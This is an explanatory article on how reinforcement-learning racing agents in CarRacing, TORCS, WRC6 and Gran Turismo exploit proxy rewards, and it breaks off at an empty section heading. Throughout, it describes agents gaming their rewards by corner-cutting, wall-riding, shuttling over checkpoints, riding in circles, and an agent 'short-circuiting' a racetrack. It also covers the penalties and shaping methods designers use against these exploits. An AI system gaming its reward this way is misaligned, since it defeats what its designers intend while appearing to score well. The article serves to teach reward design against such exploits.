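# Corner-cutting, wall-riding and back-and-forth driving in racing game agents, and the penalties meant to stop them

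## How a racing agent is rewarded, and three ways to exploit the reward

A racing game agent is a computer program that drives a car in a simulated race. Researchers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score, the reward, that its designer defines. Designers of racing agents want fast, legal laps, but lap time is hard to learn from, so they usually reward something close to it, most often the distance the car has advanced along the track. Some agents have earned this reward in ways their designers did not intend, such as sliding round bends against a guard rail, crossing the grass on the inside of a corner, or driving back and forth over the same few metres of road.

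Most of the well-documented cases come from five simulators. CarRacing is a small game seen from above, with a new random track for every run. Its rules are on the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing* page. TORCS is a car racing simulator with fairly simple physics and graphics. World Rally Championship 6 (WRC6) is a commercial rally game. *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues, 2018) uses it for its more realistic grip, its sharp turns and slopes, and a random element that makes every run different. Gran Turismo Sport is a PlayStation 4 game by Polyphony Digital, realistic enough that the FIA, the governing body of world motorsport, sanctions it. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent Sony AI trained in that game to race the best human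 players. Gran Turismo 7 is the next game in the series.

### States, actions and the sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning treats driving as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, for example the car's speed and the shape of the road ahead. It then chooses an action, such as a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. The simulator advances by a fraction of a second and returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions (here a neural network), and training adjusts it to increase the expected sum of rewards.

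Later rewards usually count for less in that sum. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity to maximise, the return, as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, and γ is the discount factor, in practice a number just below 1.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward function as the main tool a designer has for communicating the behaviour they want. It gives the example of winning races with good sportsmanship, which most people would recognise on sight but which is very hard to write as a formula. Anything the designer leaves out of the formula affects training only through its effect on the rewards that are in it. If the formula has no term for hitting walls, for example, a car that hits one loses only the later reward it misses by slowing down.

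### Why designers pay for progress and not for lap time

A good driver takes about 114 seconds to lap the Lago Maggiore circuit in Gran Turismo Sport. At ten decisions a second, an agent would make about 1,140 decisions before receiving its lap time. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) call lap time a very sparse signal because, when it changes, it is hard to tell which action changed it. An untrained agent may never reach the finish line, in which case it has no lap time at all. Jaritz and colleagues had the same problem in the rally game, where the score arrives at the end of the track, so they computed a reward at every frame instead.

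The usual substitute is the progress reward, which rewards a car for the distance it has advanced along the track since the last time step. Because the car may be anywhere across the track's width, the designer uses centreline projection, which finds the point on the track's middle line nearest to the car and measures how far along the line that point is from the start. If the point moves from 412 m to 417 m in one step, the reward is 5. At ten steps a second, that is 50 metres a second, or 180 km/h.

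Over one complete lap these rewards add up to the length of the track, whatever the car's speed. Driving faster still helps, because the car collects the same total sooner. Fuchs and colleagues trained on runs of 100 seconds each, and in a fixed time a faster car covers more ground. Bári (2025), in *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments*, derives the same reward from a dashboard figure that racing drivers watch, which compares their time at each point of the track with a reference lap. If the reference lap is a car moving along the centreline at constant speed, the time gained in a step equals the progress made in that step divided by the reference speed, minus the fixed duration of the step. Maximising the time gained therefore maximises progress. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) uses this reward for the same reason.

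### The discount factor in seconds

A discount factor is easier to judge as a length of time. Murphy gives the conversion γ = 1 − 1/T, where T is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With γ = 0.98, T is 50 steps, which last five seconds at ten decisions a second. Equivalently, the agent values the future as if each step had a 2% chance of being the last. Rewards more than five seconds away still count, because the weights fade gradually. The table gives the weights for the discount factors that Fuchs and colleagues used with two different cars and that Wurman and colleagues used for GT Sophy, all at ten decisions a second in training.

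| Agent | Discount factor | Horizon | Weight of a reward 5 s away | Weight of a reward 10 s away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gran Turismo Sport, Mazda Demio | 0.98 | 5.0 s | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Gran Turismo Sport, Audi TT Cup | 0.982 | 5.6 s | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| GT Sophy | 0.9896 | 9.6 s | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The discount factor matters for braking, which loses progress now and gains it later. In an example with invented numbers, braking for a bend loses a car 10 m over the next second and gains it 20 m about six seconds from now, because the car leaves the bend faster. Braking is clearly right over the whole lap. But at a discount factor of 0.98, the later gain is worth only about 6 m now and the loss about 9 m, so the agent does better by not braking. At 0.9896 the gain is worth nearly 11 m, and braking is better. Real bends often return the lost progress sooner, so the effect should be strongest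 where a mistake loses little in the first few seconds.

Fuchs and colleagues describe a trade-off in raising the discount factor. A higher factor, such as 0.999, brings the sum closer to lap time, but it also brings back some of the trouble with lap time. Each action shares the credit for a long stretch of later driving, and the signal gets noisier.

### Three exploits

Corner-cutting means leaving the legal track on the inside of a bend or chicane (a quick left-right or right-left kink) to gain time. It exploits centreline projection, which gives a car a position on the track even when the car is on the grass. In a hypothetical chicane with 120 m of centreline between two points 100 m apart, a car that goes through legally at 30 metres a second earns a reward of 120 in four seconds. A car that drives straight across at 60 metres a second earns the same reward in 1.7 seconds, mostly because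 it doesn't slow down and partly because its path is shorter. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) gives cutting corners as its example of a loophole that the reward has to close.

Wall-riding means letting a wall or guard rail turn the car instead of braking and steering. Some researchers call it grinding or sliding. It depends on a reward with no term for contact, so that the agent loses only speed by touching the wall. A short discount horizon encourages it further by giving less weight to the later benefit of braking. Fuchs and colleagues encountered it in 2020. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) uses a penalty to keep the agent from "exploiting walls to quickly change its direction of movement".

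Back-and-forth driving means moving forwards and backwards over the same stretch to collect the same reward again. It works when the reward function rewards reaching a place but doesn't penalize leaving it. The risk is greatest with a checkpoint reward, a fixed amount that the car receives for crossing a marked line or touching a marked tile. Murphy gives a similar example from football, where an agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it, let go and touch it again instead of playing the match.

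The progress reward resists this exploit as long as it is negative when the car moves backward. A car that rolls from 412 m to 417 m earns 5, and a car that rolls back loses 5. Discounting leaves a small remainder, because the loss comes one step later and counts as 4.9. A car that alternates like this forever collects about 2.5 in total, against 250 for one that keeps going at 5 m a step. Murphy also cites a 1999 proof that a bonus of the form γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) never changes which policy is best, where Φ is any score for a state, such as distance along the centreline. Under this bonus, a loop back to the starting point earns exactly what standing still would. The progress reward is the same expression without the γ, and this difference creates the incentive to go fast. If the exact form were the only reward in an endless run, every way of driving would earn the same.

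### Breaking a rule and exploiting a reward

Corner-cutting breaks a rule of the race, and it becomes an exploit when the designer leaves that rule out of the reward function. Because it shortens the lap, a reward based on lap time itself would encourage it just as much if it had no term for the edge of the track, so making the reward a closer proxy for lap time does not prevent it. Driving back and forth over a checkpoint gains nothing under the rules of any race, because the car never finishes, and a reward based on lap time would eliminate it. Sony AI counts avoiding the barriers among the rules of racing, but whether wall-riding saves time depends on how much speed the simulator takes from a car that touches the wall.

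In Gran Turismo Sport, a car is off course when three or more of its tyres are out of bounds, so it can legally drive with two tyres over the line. Wurman and colleagues let the game decide when a car was off course, because kerbs and some tarmac beyond the track edge often count as in bounds.

A car that swings from the outside of the track to the inside of a bend and out again is taking the ordinary racing line, as good human drivers do. This line uses the full legal width to make the curve gentler, so the car can carry more speed before its tyres lose grip. On a map it can look like mild corner-cutting, but it breaks no rule and doesn't exploit the progress reward, which is meant to encourage faster legal lines. Penalising every metre of distance from the centreline will suppress the racing line along with the cheating.

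### What a designer can change

The most common remedy is a penalty term, a negative part of the reward that applies when a stated event occurs, such as contact with a wall. Its penalty weight sets how much it counts against progress, and is hard to choose. Many recent off-course penalties multiply the time spent outside the track by the car's speed, which gives the distance driven outside it. In the invented chicane, the car that goes straight on covers 100 m off course, so at a weight of 1 it loses 100 of its 120 in progress reward. But by the time the legal car leaves the chicane, the car that cut it has driven on for 2.3 seconds and gained another 140. Before discounting, the weight would have to exceed 1.4 to make the cut worse than following the track, and a different chicane would need a different weight. Too heavy a weight can teach the agent to stay parked, since that avoids the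 penalty.

Masking sets a reward to zero while a condition holds, for example while the car is off course. GT Sophy's designers masked off-course progress and also added a penalty, and the chicane suggests why they wanted both. With masking alone, the car that cuts the chicane earns nothing for 1.7 seconds and then 140 on the road beyond, while the legal car earns 120. Discounting at 0.98 makes the two totals about equal, but the cutting car is still travelling faster.

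Ending the episode (one training run) stops all further reward. For a car earning 5 a step at a discount factor of γ = 0.98, the lost future reward is worth 250, so ending the episode is severe even without an added penalty. Bári ends the episode, with a penalty, if the car leaves the track, turns back, moves backwards, suffers damage or makes too little progress within a set time. *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the track into numbered sections, and entering one out of order ends the episode and deducts 10 points. The measure can backfire when the rewards ahead are mostly negative, because the agent then gets a higher total by ending the episode early.

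The last option is to change what the reward measures, either by rewarding each tile only once or by subtracting distance lost as well as adding distance gained. This addresses the cause of back-and-forth driving, whereas a penalty for reversing only makes it less rewarding.

Designers mostly combine these tools. *Self-Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Superbike Racing in Simulation* (Ghisi, Essenziale and colleagues, 2026) trains a motorbike rider with twelve weighted terms, of which only progress is meant to be a positive reward. The other eleven are penalties for leaving the track, touching a wall, standing still, moving backwards and various kinds of unstable riding. The run restarts if the bike falls or stays in a penalised condition too long. The team set the weights by expert judgement. The reward also multiplies progress by −1 when the bike points more than 90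 degrees away from the direction of the track. If progress is already negative when the bike rides the wrong way, this multiplier turns the loss into a gain, so it makes sense only if the simulator counts distance as positive in both directions. In that case, a bike that faces forwards but rolls backwards would also earn progress, which may be why the reward needs a separate penalty for moving backwards.

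## CarRacing and checkpoint rewards: paying for the same stretch twice

Suppose each checkpoint gives a car 1 point every time the car crosses it, and checkpoints are ten seconds apart. A car that keeps driving scores 1 point every ten seconds, while a car that rolls back and forth over the same checkpoint, crossing it every two seconds, scores 5 points in that time. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published agent. In general, driving back and forth scores more whenever the car can get back to the last checkpoint sooner than it can reach the next one.

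Discounting increases the advantage of shuttling over driving on. At ten decisions a second and GT Sophy's discount factor of 0.9896, a crossing two seconds away counts for 0.81 of a point and one ten seconds away for 0.35. Summed over an endless run, shuttling is worth about 4.3 points and driving on about 0.54, a ratio of eight instead of five. At a discount factor of 0.98, it is thirteen. An untrained agent is also likely to find the shuttle first, because it can wobble back over a line by accident long before it can drive for ten seconds without a mistake.

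Rewarding only forward crossings reduces the incentive to shuttle but doesn't remove it. The shuttling car then gets one reward per round trip, or one every four seconds, which is still two and a half times the rate it would get by driving on.

### Why signed progress nearly closes the loop

The progress reward takes back on the return trip what it paid on the way out, apart from the small remainder that discounting leaves. For a car that alternates 5 m forward and 5 m back, that remainder is

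5 − 5γ + 5γ² − 5γ³ + … = 5/(1 + γ)

which is about 2.5 m at γ = 0.9896. A car that drives on at 5 m a step collects 5/(1 − γ), about 481 m.

Longer shuttles leave more net reward. If a car could change direction instantly, driving forward for five seconds, then back for five, and so on forever would be worth about 123 m. That is always less than driving on at the same speed, but more than driving on at 1 m a step, which is worth 96 m. In principle, an agent facing a very long slow stretch could therefore prefer to shuttle on the fast road before it. This is unlikely to matter in practice, because the slow stretch would have to last much longer than the agent's horizon of about ten seconds. GT Sophy's overtaking bonus follows the same principle, since the car loses as much when it is passed as it gains by passing.

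### Which extra rewards are safe

The 1999 proof that Murphy cites is from Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It shows which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best behavior. Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and two of its well-known failures are loops of this kind.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplify the case to a short chain of positions. Every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one back earns 1 point in total. Riding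 straight to the goal earns 106, so looping earns more after a little over 200 steps.

The other is the football player from Murphy's overview. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) traces it to the 1999 paper and describes a robot that learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), point out that a designer could try to fix either case by rebalancing the bonus against the main reward, but that this is tricky in practice. A more reliable fix is to make the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero. In Klassen's chain, that means subtracting 3 points for each step back, so the agent loses 2 points each time round the loop.

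The discounted version of this rule is the bonus γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state), and the reason it works is short. Write Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ for the scores of the states an agent passes through. The bonuses it collects are

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

Every score after the first is added once and subtracted once with the same weight, so the sum is −Φ₀. This depends only on where the agent started, so the bonus shifts every policy's total by the same amount and cannot change how the policies rank. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any bonus of another form may make a worse policy look best.

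One of their experiments resembles a race with checkpoints. An agent on a grid had to collect numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, and Φ estimated the remaining time from the number of flags it held. Because the state records which flags the agent has, going back to an old one doesn't raise the score. The same idea would work for a car, with Φ as the number of checkpoints it has passed in order.

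The theorem is about the best policy, which training may not reach. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), a paper on teaching a humanoid robot to run, points out that the choice of network and the way the agent explores can keep it from reaching the optimum in any reasonable time, so two rewards with the same best policy can still produce agents that drive differently.

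### How CarRacing pays for tiles

CarRacing divides its road into tiles and rewards only the first visit to each one, so an agent can't collect the reward for the same stretch twice. The Farama Foundation gives the reward as −0.1 for every frame and +1000/N for each new tile visited, where N is the number of tiles on the track. A run ends when the car has visited every tile, or after 1,000 frames. A car that finishes in 732 frames scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (2021), N varies from 250 to 350, and an agent solves the task if it averages at least 900 over 100 consecutive runs.

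A GitHub bug report (AUnicyclingProgrammer, *"CarRacing-v3" Appears to Reset before Completing a Lap*) reprints the source code, in which each tile has a yes-or-no marker. When the car first touches a tile, the program sets the marker, adds 1000/N to the reward, where N is the number of tiles in the track, and raises the count of visited tiles. Later contacts add nothing. The game runs at 50 frames a second and deducts 0.1 points per frame, so a car driving back and forth over visited tiles loses 5 points a second.

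A car that strays from the track past the edge of the playing field gets −100, and the run ends. The frame penalties for a whole run also add up to 100, so a hopelessly lost agent can't improve its score by driving off the edge to end the run early.

### When skipping a tile pays

With N = 300, a tile is worth 3.33 points, which equals the time penalty for 33 frames, or two thirds of a second. This figure ranges from 40 frames on the shortest tracks to 29 on the longest. Considered in isolation, a cut across the grass that misses one tile therefore raises the score if it saves more than 33 frames.

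Cutting a corner in CarRacing almost never raises the score if it means skipping tiles. A car that laps 300 tiles in 732 frames spends about 2.4 frames on each, so skipping a tile saves roughly 2.4 frames of time penalty but loses a reward equal to 33 frames of it. The cut would help only if it avoided a place where the car is barely moving.

Skipping a tile also keeps the lap from counting as finished. An earlier version of the Farama Foundation's page said that visiting 95% of the tiles would complete a lap. The user AUnicyclingProgrammer trained an agent for 2.5 million steps with the threshold set at 90% and found that its runs still timed out unless it had touched every tile. Driving by hand, the same user left the road to skip at least one tile, drove the rest of the lap, and had to go round again to collect what was missing.

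The cause is in the code, which checks the 95% condition only when the car first touches the start tile. The car is already on that tile when the run begins. The Farama Foundation now acknowledges on its page that the check never triggers. The table gives the resulting scores for a 732-frame lap with N = 300.

| What the car does | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Visits every tile | 926.8 |
| Misses one tile, if the 95% rule worked | 923.5 |
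| Misses one tile a tenth of the way round, collects it on a second lap | 919.5 |
| Misses one tile and never collects it | 896.7 |

A single tile can lower a good lap's score below the threshold of 900. The bug makes CarRacing stricter about shortcuts than its designers intended.

Skipping tiles can raise the score in one situation, when the agent is too slow to finish within 1,000 frames. Such an agent loses the full 100 points to the frame penalty whatever it does, so only the number of tiles it visits matters. Suppose it needs 60 frames to drive through a hairpin with ten tiles but only 20 to cut across the grass. At 3.5 frames per tile, the 40 frames it saves are enough to visit about eleven tiles elsewhere, one more than it skipped. A half-trained agent might therefore learn to cut corners and have to unlearn the habit by the time it is fully trained.

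A car can also take the inside of a bend with three wheels on the grass and still get the full reward, because the program registers contact for each wheel separately and one wheel on the road is enough to collect a tile. Gran Turismo Sport would count that car as off course. In CarRacing, the only deterrent is the lower grip on grass. In a copy of the game's car model that Tang adapted, a wheel on the grass has 0.6 of the grip it has on the road. The grip needed in a bend grows with the square of the speed, so a car entirely on grass can reach only about 77% of the highest speed possible through the same bend on the road.

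*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses a simplified CarRacing and confirms that this version has no penalty for driving on the grass. It handles grass separately from the reward, using sensors that detect grass ahead, to the left and to the right of the car, and logical rules that make the agent less likely to steer onto it.

### Driving the wrong way

CarRacing has no reverse gear. The throttle in Tang's copy runs from 0 to 1, so a car can only go back by turning round. The reward doesn't depend on direction, so a car that turns round at the start and drives the whole lap the wrong way still collects every tile and loses only the time it took to turn.

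With two cars, the direction each one drives can change its reward. For *Deep Latent Competition* (2021), Schwarting, Seyde and colleagues built a version of CarRacing in which, on a track of N tiles, the first car to reach a tile gets 1000/N and the second gets 500/N. Suppose two equally fast cars start one just behind the other. If both drive the normal way, the leader is first on every tile and earns 1,000, while the follower earns 500. If the follower turns round at the start, the cars meet halfway. Each has then been first on half the tiles and will be second on the rest, so each earns 750. Before frame penalties, turning round gains the follower 250 points, minus whatever it loses by turning.

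In the notes to their published code, *MultiCarRacing-v0*, the designers say they worried that agents would drive backwards to be first on more tiles. They wrote a penalty for this but left it switched off because it "turned out not to be necessary" for learning. The game can also show a small flag to a car that is driving backwards, but the designers saw little effect from it.

This is decent evidence that the exploit isn't easy to learn, but weaker evidence that no agent ever used it, because an agent can learn to race well and still turn round now and then. Schwarting and colleagues report wins and scores, which wouldn't show which way a car was facing. One plausible reason for the result is that the follower loses time making a full turn on a narrow road before it reaches any tile that the leader would otherwise have taken.

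### How often has it happened?

For racing cars, the evidence on reversing and driving back and forth is mostly anecdotes and precautions. Bári penalizes turning back and moving backwards, and *MultiAgentTORCS*, code for training several cars in TORCS, ends the episode when a car faces backwards. Either safeguard could be a response to something the designers had seen or simply a sensible default, so neither shows that an agent had misbehaved.

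The bicycle is better documented, since its designers described what it did and gave the radius of its circles. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* also mentions a 2016 account by Dario Amodei of an agent that learned to "short circuit" a racetrack by repeatedly crashing into obstacles. These cases make it reasonable to expect the same of a car that gets a reward every time it passes a checkpoint. They provide little evidence of how often it happens when designers reward each checkpoint only once, or subtract distance lost, from the start.

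### Paying for speed or for a recorded route

*MicroRacer* (Asperti and Del Brutto, 2022) is a small racing game for teaching reinforcement learning, with a new random track for every run. The agent receives its speed and 19 distances to the track's edges, measured across a 60-degree view ahead. The reward is speed alone, without a long list of penalties, so the total is the distance the car covers. If the car crosses the border or goes too slowly, the run ends with a negative reward.

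They argue that ad hoc rewards, such as one for staying near the midline, easily bias an agent towards strategies that aren't the best ones. They deliberately keep the agent's information sparse to discourage students from inventing such rewards. They also criticise Amazon's DeepRacer, a simulator in which users mostly adjust the reward, for teaching that adjusting the reward is how to shape behaviour.

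Ending the run at the border stops corner-cutting, since a car that leaves the track gets no more reward. But a speed reward can still favour the slower route through a bend. For example, a car might take a 44 m outer line at 22 m/s or a 38 m inner line at 20 m/s. The inner line takes 1.9 seconds and the outer line 2.0, yet the reward per second is higher on the outer line. The speed reward also doesn't depend on direction, so a car circling on a wide piece of track would get as much reward as one lapping it at the same speed, and a wrong-way lap would be worth the same as a proper one. The border, the minimum speed and a limit on how sharply a fast car can turn all hinder circling.

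TMRL, a framework for training agents in the racing game TrackMania, instead rewards a car for each point it passes along a previously recorded lap. The points act as closely spaced checkpoints, so this is nearly a progress reward. Weaving and circling add no reward, because only advance along the recorded route counts. However, the designer must supply a route for every track, and a car that finds a better one may not be rewarded for it.

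An agent can earn the same checkpoint reward repeatedly by driving back and forth if the program moves its progress marker back when the car reverses but doesn't subtract the points earned for that stretch. Subtracting those points, or never moving the marker back, prevents this.

A hobbyist's training log, *Initial Training in Mode 2 w/ Control2*, describes a reward that mistakenly penalizes standing still more than reversing slowly. This reward is also the change in the car's position along a list of points, with a further deduction at every step. The deduction is 0.02 when the car is going slowly backwards and 0.05 otherwise, and the hobbyist noted beside the 0.02 that it should have been higher. Over 500 steps, or 25 seconds, a car standing still loses 25 in reward, while one that creeps backwards too slowly to fall back a point on the list loses 10.

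## TORCS and World Rally Championship 6: a speed reward that cannot see the guard rail

Designers working in TORCS have often rewarded the car's speed along the road, v cos α, where v is the speed and α is the angle between the car and the road. This reward needs no tiles, checkpoints or recorded routes. It equals the car's full speed when the car points straight down the road, half its speed at 60 degrees, and zero at right angles.

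Two papers from Google DeepMind used slightly different forms of this reward. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, 2015) trained one algorithm on more than 20 simulated control tasks and added TORCS to show its generality. At each step, they rewarded the car for its velocity projected onto the track direction. They deducted 1 for a collision and ended the episode if the car had made no progress after 500 frames. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2016) used a reward proportional to velocity along the centre of the track and mention no crash penalty. Their best agent, which saw only the screen image, reached roughly 75% to 90% of a human tester's score after about 12 hours of training.

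Those scores are totals of the same reward, so they measure how fast the car went but not how often it touched a wall. Lillicrap and colleagues report a best score of 1,840 and an average over five runs of −393. In some runs the agent learned to complete a circuit, while in others it learned nothing sensible. A car can only get a negative total under this reward by going backwards or colliding, so it must have done so a lot in at least one run.

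How much the 1-point deduction matters depends on the unit of speed, which Lillicrap and colleagues don't give. If it is km/h, a car scraping a wall at 80 km/h loses 1 point out of 80. If they scaled speed to values around 1, the same contact cancels roughly the whole reward.

### What the formula rewards

The table compares two ways of computing the reward, in metres per second. One projects the car's velocity onto the road. The other multiplies the car's speed, which is never negative, by the cosine of its heading.

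| What the car does | Velocity projected onto the road | Speed times cosine of heading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drives forwards at 20 m/s | 20 | 20 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses at 5 m/s with its nose pointing forwards | −5 | 5 |
| Turns round and drives the wrong way at 20 m/s | −20 | −20 |
| Slides at 20 m/s, nose along the road but moving at 45 degrees to it | 14 | 20 |
| Scrapes along a barrier at 20 m/s | 20 | 20 |

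The second version rewards reversing unless the speed is recorded as negative when the car moves backwards. TORCS records it this way in its reading of speed along the car's own axis.

The projected version behaves much like the progress reward, since a car that rolls back loses what it gained, but on a bend the gain and loss don't cancel exactly. On a right-angle bend with a centreline radius of 50 m, a car that goes forwards 4 m outside the centreline and comes back 4 m inside it gains about 13 m per round trip. It would have gained 157 m by driving the same distance forwards, so this loop is not a problem.

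A car that cuts a corner also gets slightly less from the speed reward than from the progress reward. In the invented chicane, where the centreline is 120 m long and the straight line across the grass is 100 m, the cutting car gets 120 from the progress reward. It gets at most 100 from the speed reward, because the total can't exceed the distance the car drives.

A barrier runs parallel to the road, so a car leaning on it has α = 0 and earns its full speed as reward, as it would in the middle of the road. If the car gets round a bend at 18 m/s by leaning on the rail, it earns 18 a second, compared with 15 if it brakes and steers round at 15 m/s.

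### Sliding along the guard rail in WRC6

Jaritz and colleagues tried the speed reward in the rally game and found that it did not stop the car from sliding along the guard rail. They attribute this to the rail following the angle of the road.

The agent's short horizon probably made this worse, because it gave the agent little incentive to brake now for a faster exit later. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) wrote to the researchers behind ten driving agents, including this one, for details missing from their papers. Their *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* gives the discount factor as 0.99 at 30 decisions a second, a horizon of only 3.3 seconds. A reward five seconds away counts for 0.22 of its value, compared with 0.59 for GT Sophy.

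Jaritz and colleagues changed the reward to

R = v(cos α − d)

where d is the distance from the middle of the road. A car on the rail is as far from the middle as it can get, so the rail becomes the worst place to drive even though the formula says nothing about contact. They credit an earlier TORCS tutorial, by yanpanlau (2016), in *300 lines of python code to demonstrate DDPG with Keras*, with a similar conclusion: the distance penalty quickly teaches the car to stay in the middle.

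They also tried two versions that use the road width w, so that a car could move about on the road at little or no cost:

- R = v(cos α − max(d − w/2, 0)), which penalises distance only beyond the edge of the road
- R = v(cos α − 1/(1 + e^(−4(|d| − w/2)))), in which the penalty rises smoothly from almost 0 in the middle to almost 1 off the road

The next table shows the share of its speed that a car earns under each reward when it points straight along the road. It assumes a road 6 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide and d in metres. Jaritz and colleagues don't state the unit of d, and a different unit would change the figures for all three penalties.

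| Position of the car | Speed only | Distance penalty | Penalty beyond the edge | Smooth penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle of the road | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 m from the middle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.1 m, touching a rail at the road's edge | 1 | −1.1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 3 m, half off the road | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 m | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.02 |

To compare the four rewards, Jaritz and colleagues retrained the agent on a single track, using the smaller neural network of Mnih and colleagues and changing only the reward. With the speed reward, the car averaged 106.3 km/h and hit something 9.2 times per kilometre. With the plain distance penalty, it averaged 91.4 km/h and hit something 2.3 times per kilometre. With all three distance rewards, the agent had far fewer hits and learned faster than with the speed reward.

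The version with a penalty only beyond the edge did worst of the three. Jaritz and colleagues suspect that its flat stretch gives the learning algorithm too little to learn from. Another possible reason, judging from the table, is that this reward does not penalize contact with a rail right at the edge of the road, because the middle of the car is still over the road. The smooth version barely penalizes this contact either, though, so this can't be the whole explanation.

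The rougher driver was also faster. At those averages, it takes 33.9 seconds to drive a kilometre with the speed reward and 39.4 with the distance penalty. Some of the difference may come from taking more risks in general, but it fits the idea that leaning on the rail in WRC6 is faster than driving properly, at least for an agent of this quality.

### The main run, and the missing racing line

For their main experiment, Jaritz and colleagues trained an agent on three tracks, one snow, one mountain and one coast, totalling 29.6 km. Nine copies of the game ran at once, and after a failed run the car restarted from a random checkpoint. The agent received a small camera image and its speed. After 140 million steps, or about 54 days of driving time, it averaged 72.88 km/h and covered 0.72 km per run. It hit scenery 5.44 times per kilometre, or about once every nine seconds.

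The reward had no term for collisions, but they still became rarer during training because each one slows the car down. Jaritz and colleagues add that even the best human players they watched hit the scenery. These figures date from 2018 and come from a network with only a few layers, and later agents in other games have beaten champions. The figures are still useful for comparing rewards, but they are a poor guide to how well a learned driver can do.

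The cars did not learn to take bends on the inside. Jaritz and colleagues attribute this to a lack of anticipation and to the car constantly trying to stay in the middle. The lack of anticipation comes partly from the 3.3-second horizon, and the attempt to stay in the middle comes directly from the distance penalty.

The penalty strongly discourages a racing line. Suppose a right-angle bend has a centreline radius of 30 m and a car can use 2 m of road on either side of the middle. The racing line is then an arc with a radius of about 42 m. Cornering speed grows with the square root of the radius, so the car can go about 18% faster. If it averages 1.2 m from the middle, its reward with d in metres is negative. Even with the much milder penalty where d is a fraction of the road's half-width, its reward is only 0.6 × 1.18 = 0.71 of what it would get by staying in the middle.

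A more recent TORCS agent supports this reading. Bári trained a camera-based driver on the progress reward, with no term for distance from the middle of the track. It learned to approach a bend from the outside, touch the inside edge at about its lowest speed and drift out again at full throttle. The comparison is imperfect because the simulator was different, the training was about seven times as long and the horizon was ten seconds. But it shows that a car can learn a racing line from the reward alone when the reward doesn't favour the middle of the track.

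### Other penalties in TORCS

Most TORCS designers have also wanted the car to stop weaving, so they subtract speed across the road as well as distance from its middle. Wang, Jia and Weng (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, used

R = V cos θ − aV sin θ − bV|p| − c|p|

where V is the car's forward speed, θ is its angle to the road, and a, b and c are weights. The position p is 0 in the middle of the track and 1 or −1 at its edges. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar reward for TORCS.

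Only the two position terms penalise wall-riding, because a car sliding along a barrier has θ = 0, which makes the sideways term zero. With b = 1 and c = 0, a 2 m wide car pressed against a wall at the edge of a 12 m track has p = 0.83 and keeps 17% of its reward.

The last term, c|p|, applies even when the car is standing still, unless it is exactly in the middle. All the other terms shrink to zero as the speed drops, so a car in a bad position can escape them by stopping.

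As printed, the formula gives a higher reward to a car that points to one side of the road, because TORCS gives θ a sign and the sine has no absolute value around it. The reward in *Formula RL* (2021), V(cos θ − sin θ − |distance to the axis|), has the same form. In the middle of the road, a car pointing 45 degrees to one side would earn 1.41 times its speed, and one pointing 45 degrees to the other side would earn nothing. Wang and colleagues say they want to punish speed across the track, so their code presumably takes the absolute value. Anyone who copied the formula literally would get a car biased to one side.

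*Formula RL* also addresses the missing racing line. It points out that the middle of the track is unlikely to give the best driving, and tries measuring θ and the distance from a racing line instead. The agent treats this line, taken from an existing TORCS computer driver called Tita, as a loose reference to improve on. This replaces the pull towards the middle with one towards Tita's line, so how far the agent can improve depends on how heavily the reward penalises leaving that line.

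The reward in *Formula RL* also subtracts damage, which TORCS calculates in proportion to the force of each impact. That should discourage a head-on crash much more than a long, gentle scrape. In Gran Turismo Sport, Fuchs and colleagues instead penalised wall contact according to the car's speed.

In *Learning predictive representations in autonomous driving to improve deep reinforcement learning*, Graves, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2020) trained in TORCS on driving between lane markings, with a reward based on speed, road angle and position in the lane. They wanted the car to follow the centre of its lane, so a reward that depends on the centre measures the goal directly. In racing, such a reward is only an indirect way to teach an agent to avoid walls.

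### Ending the episode

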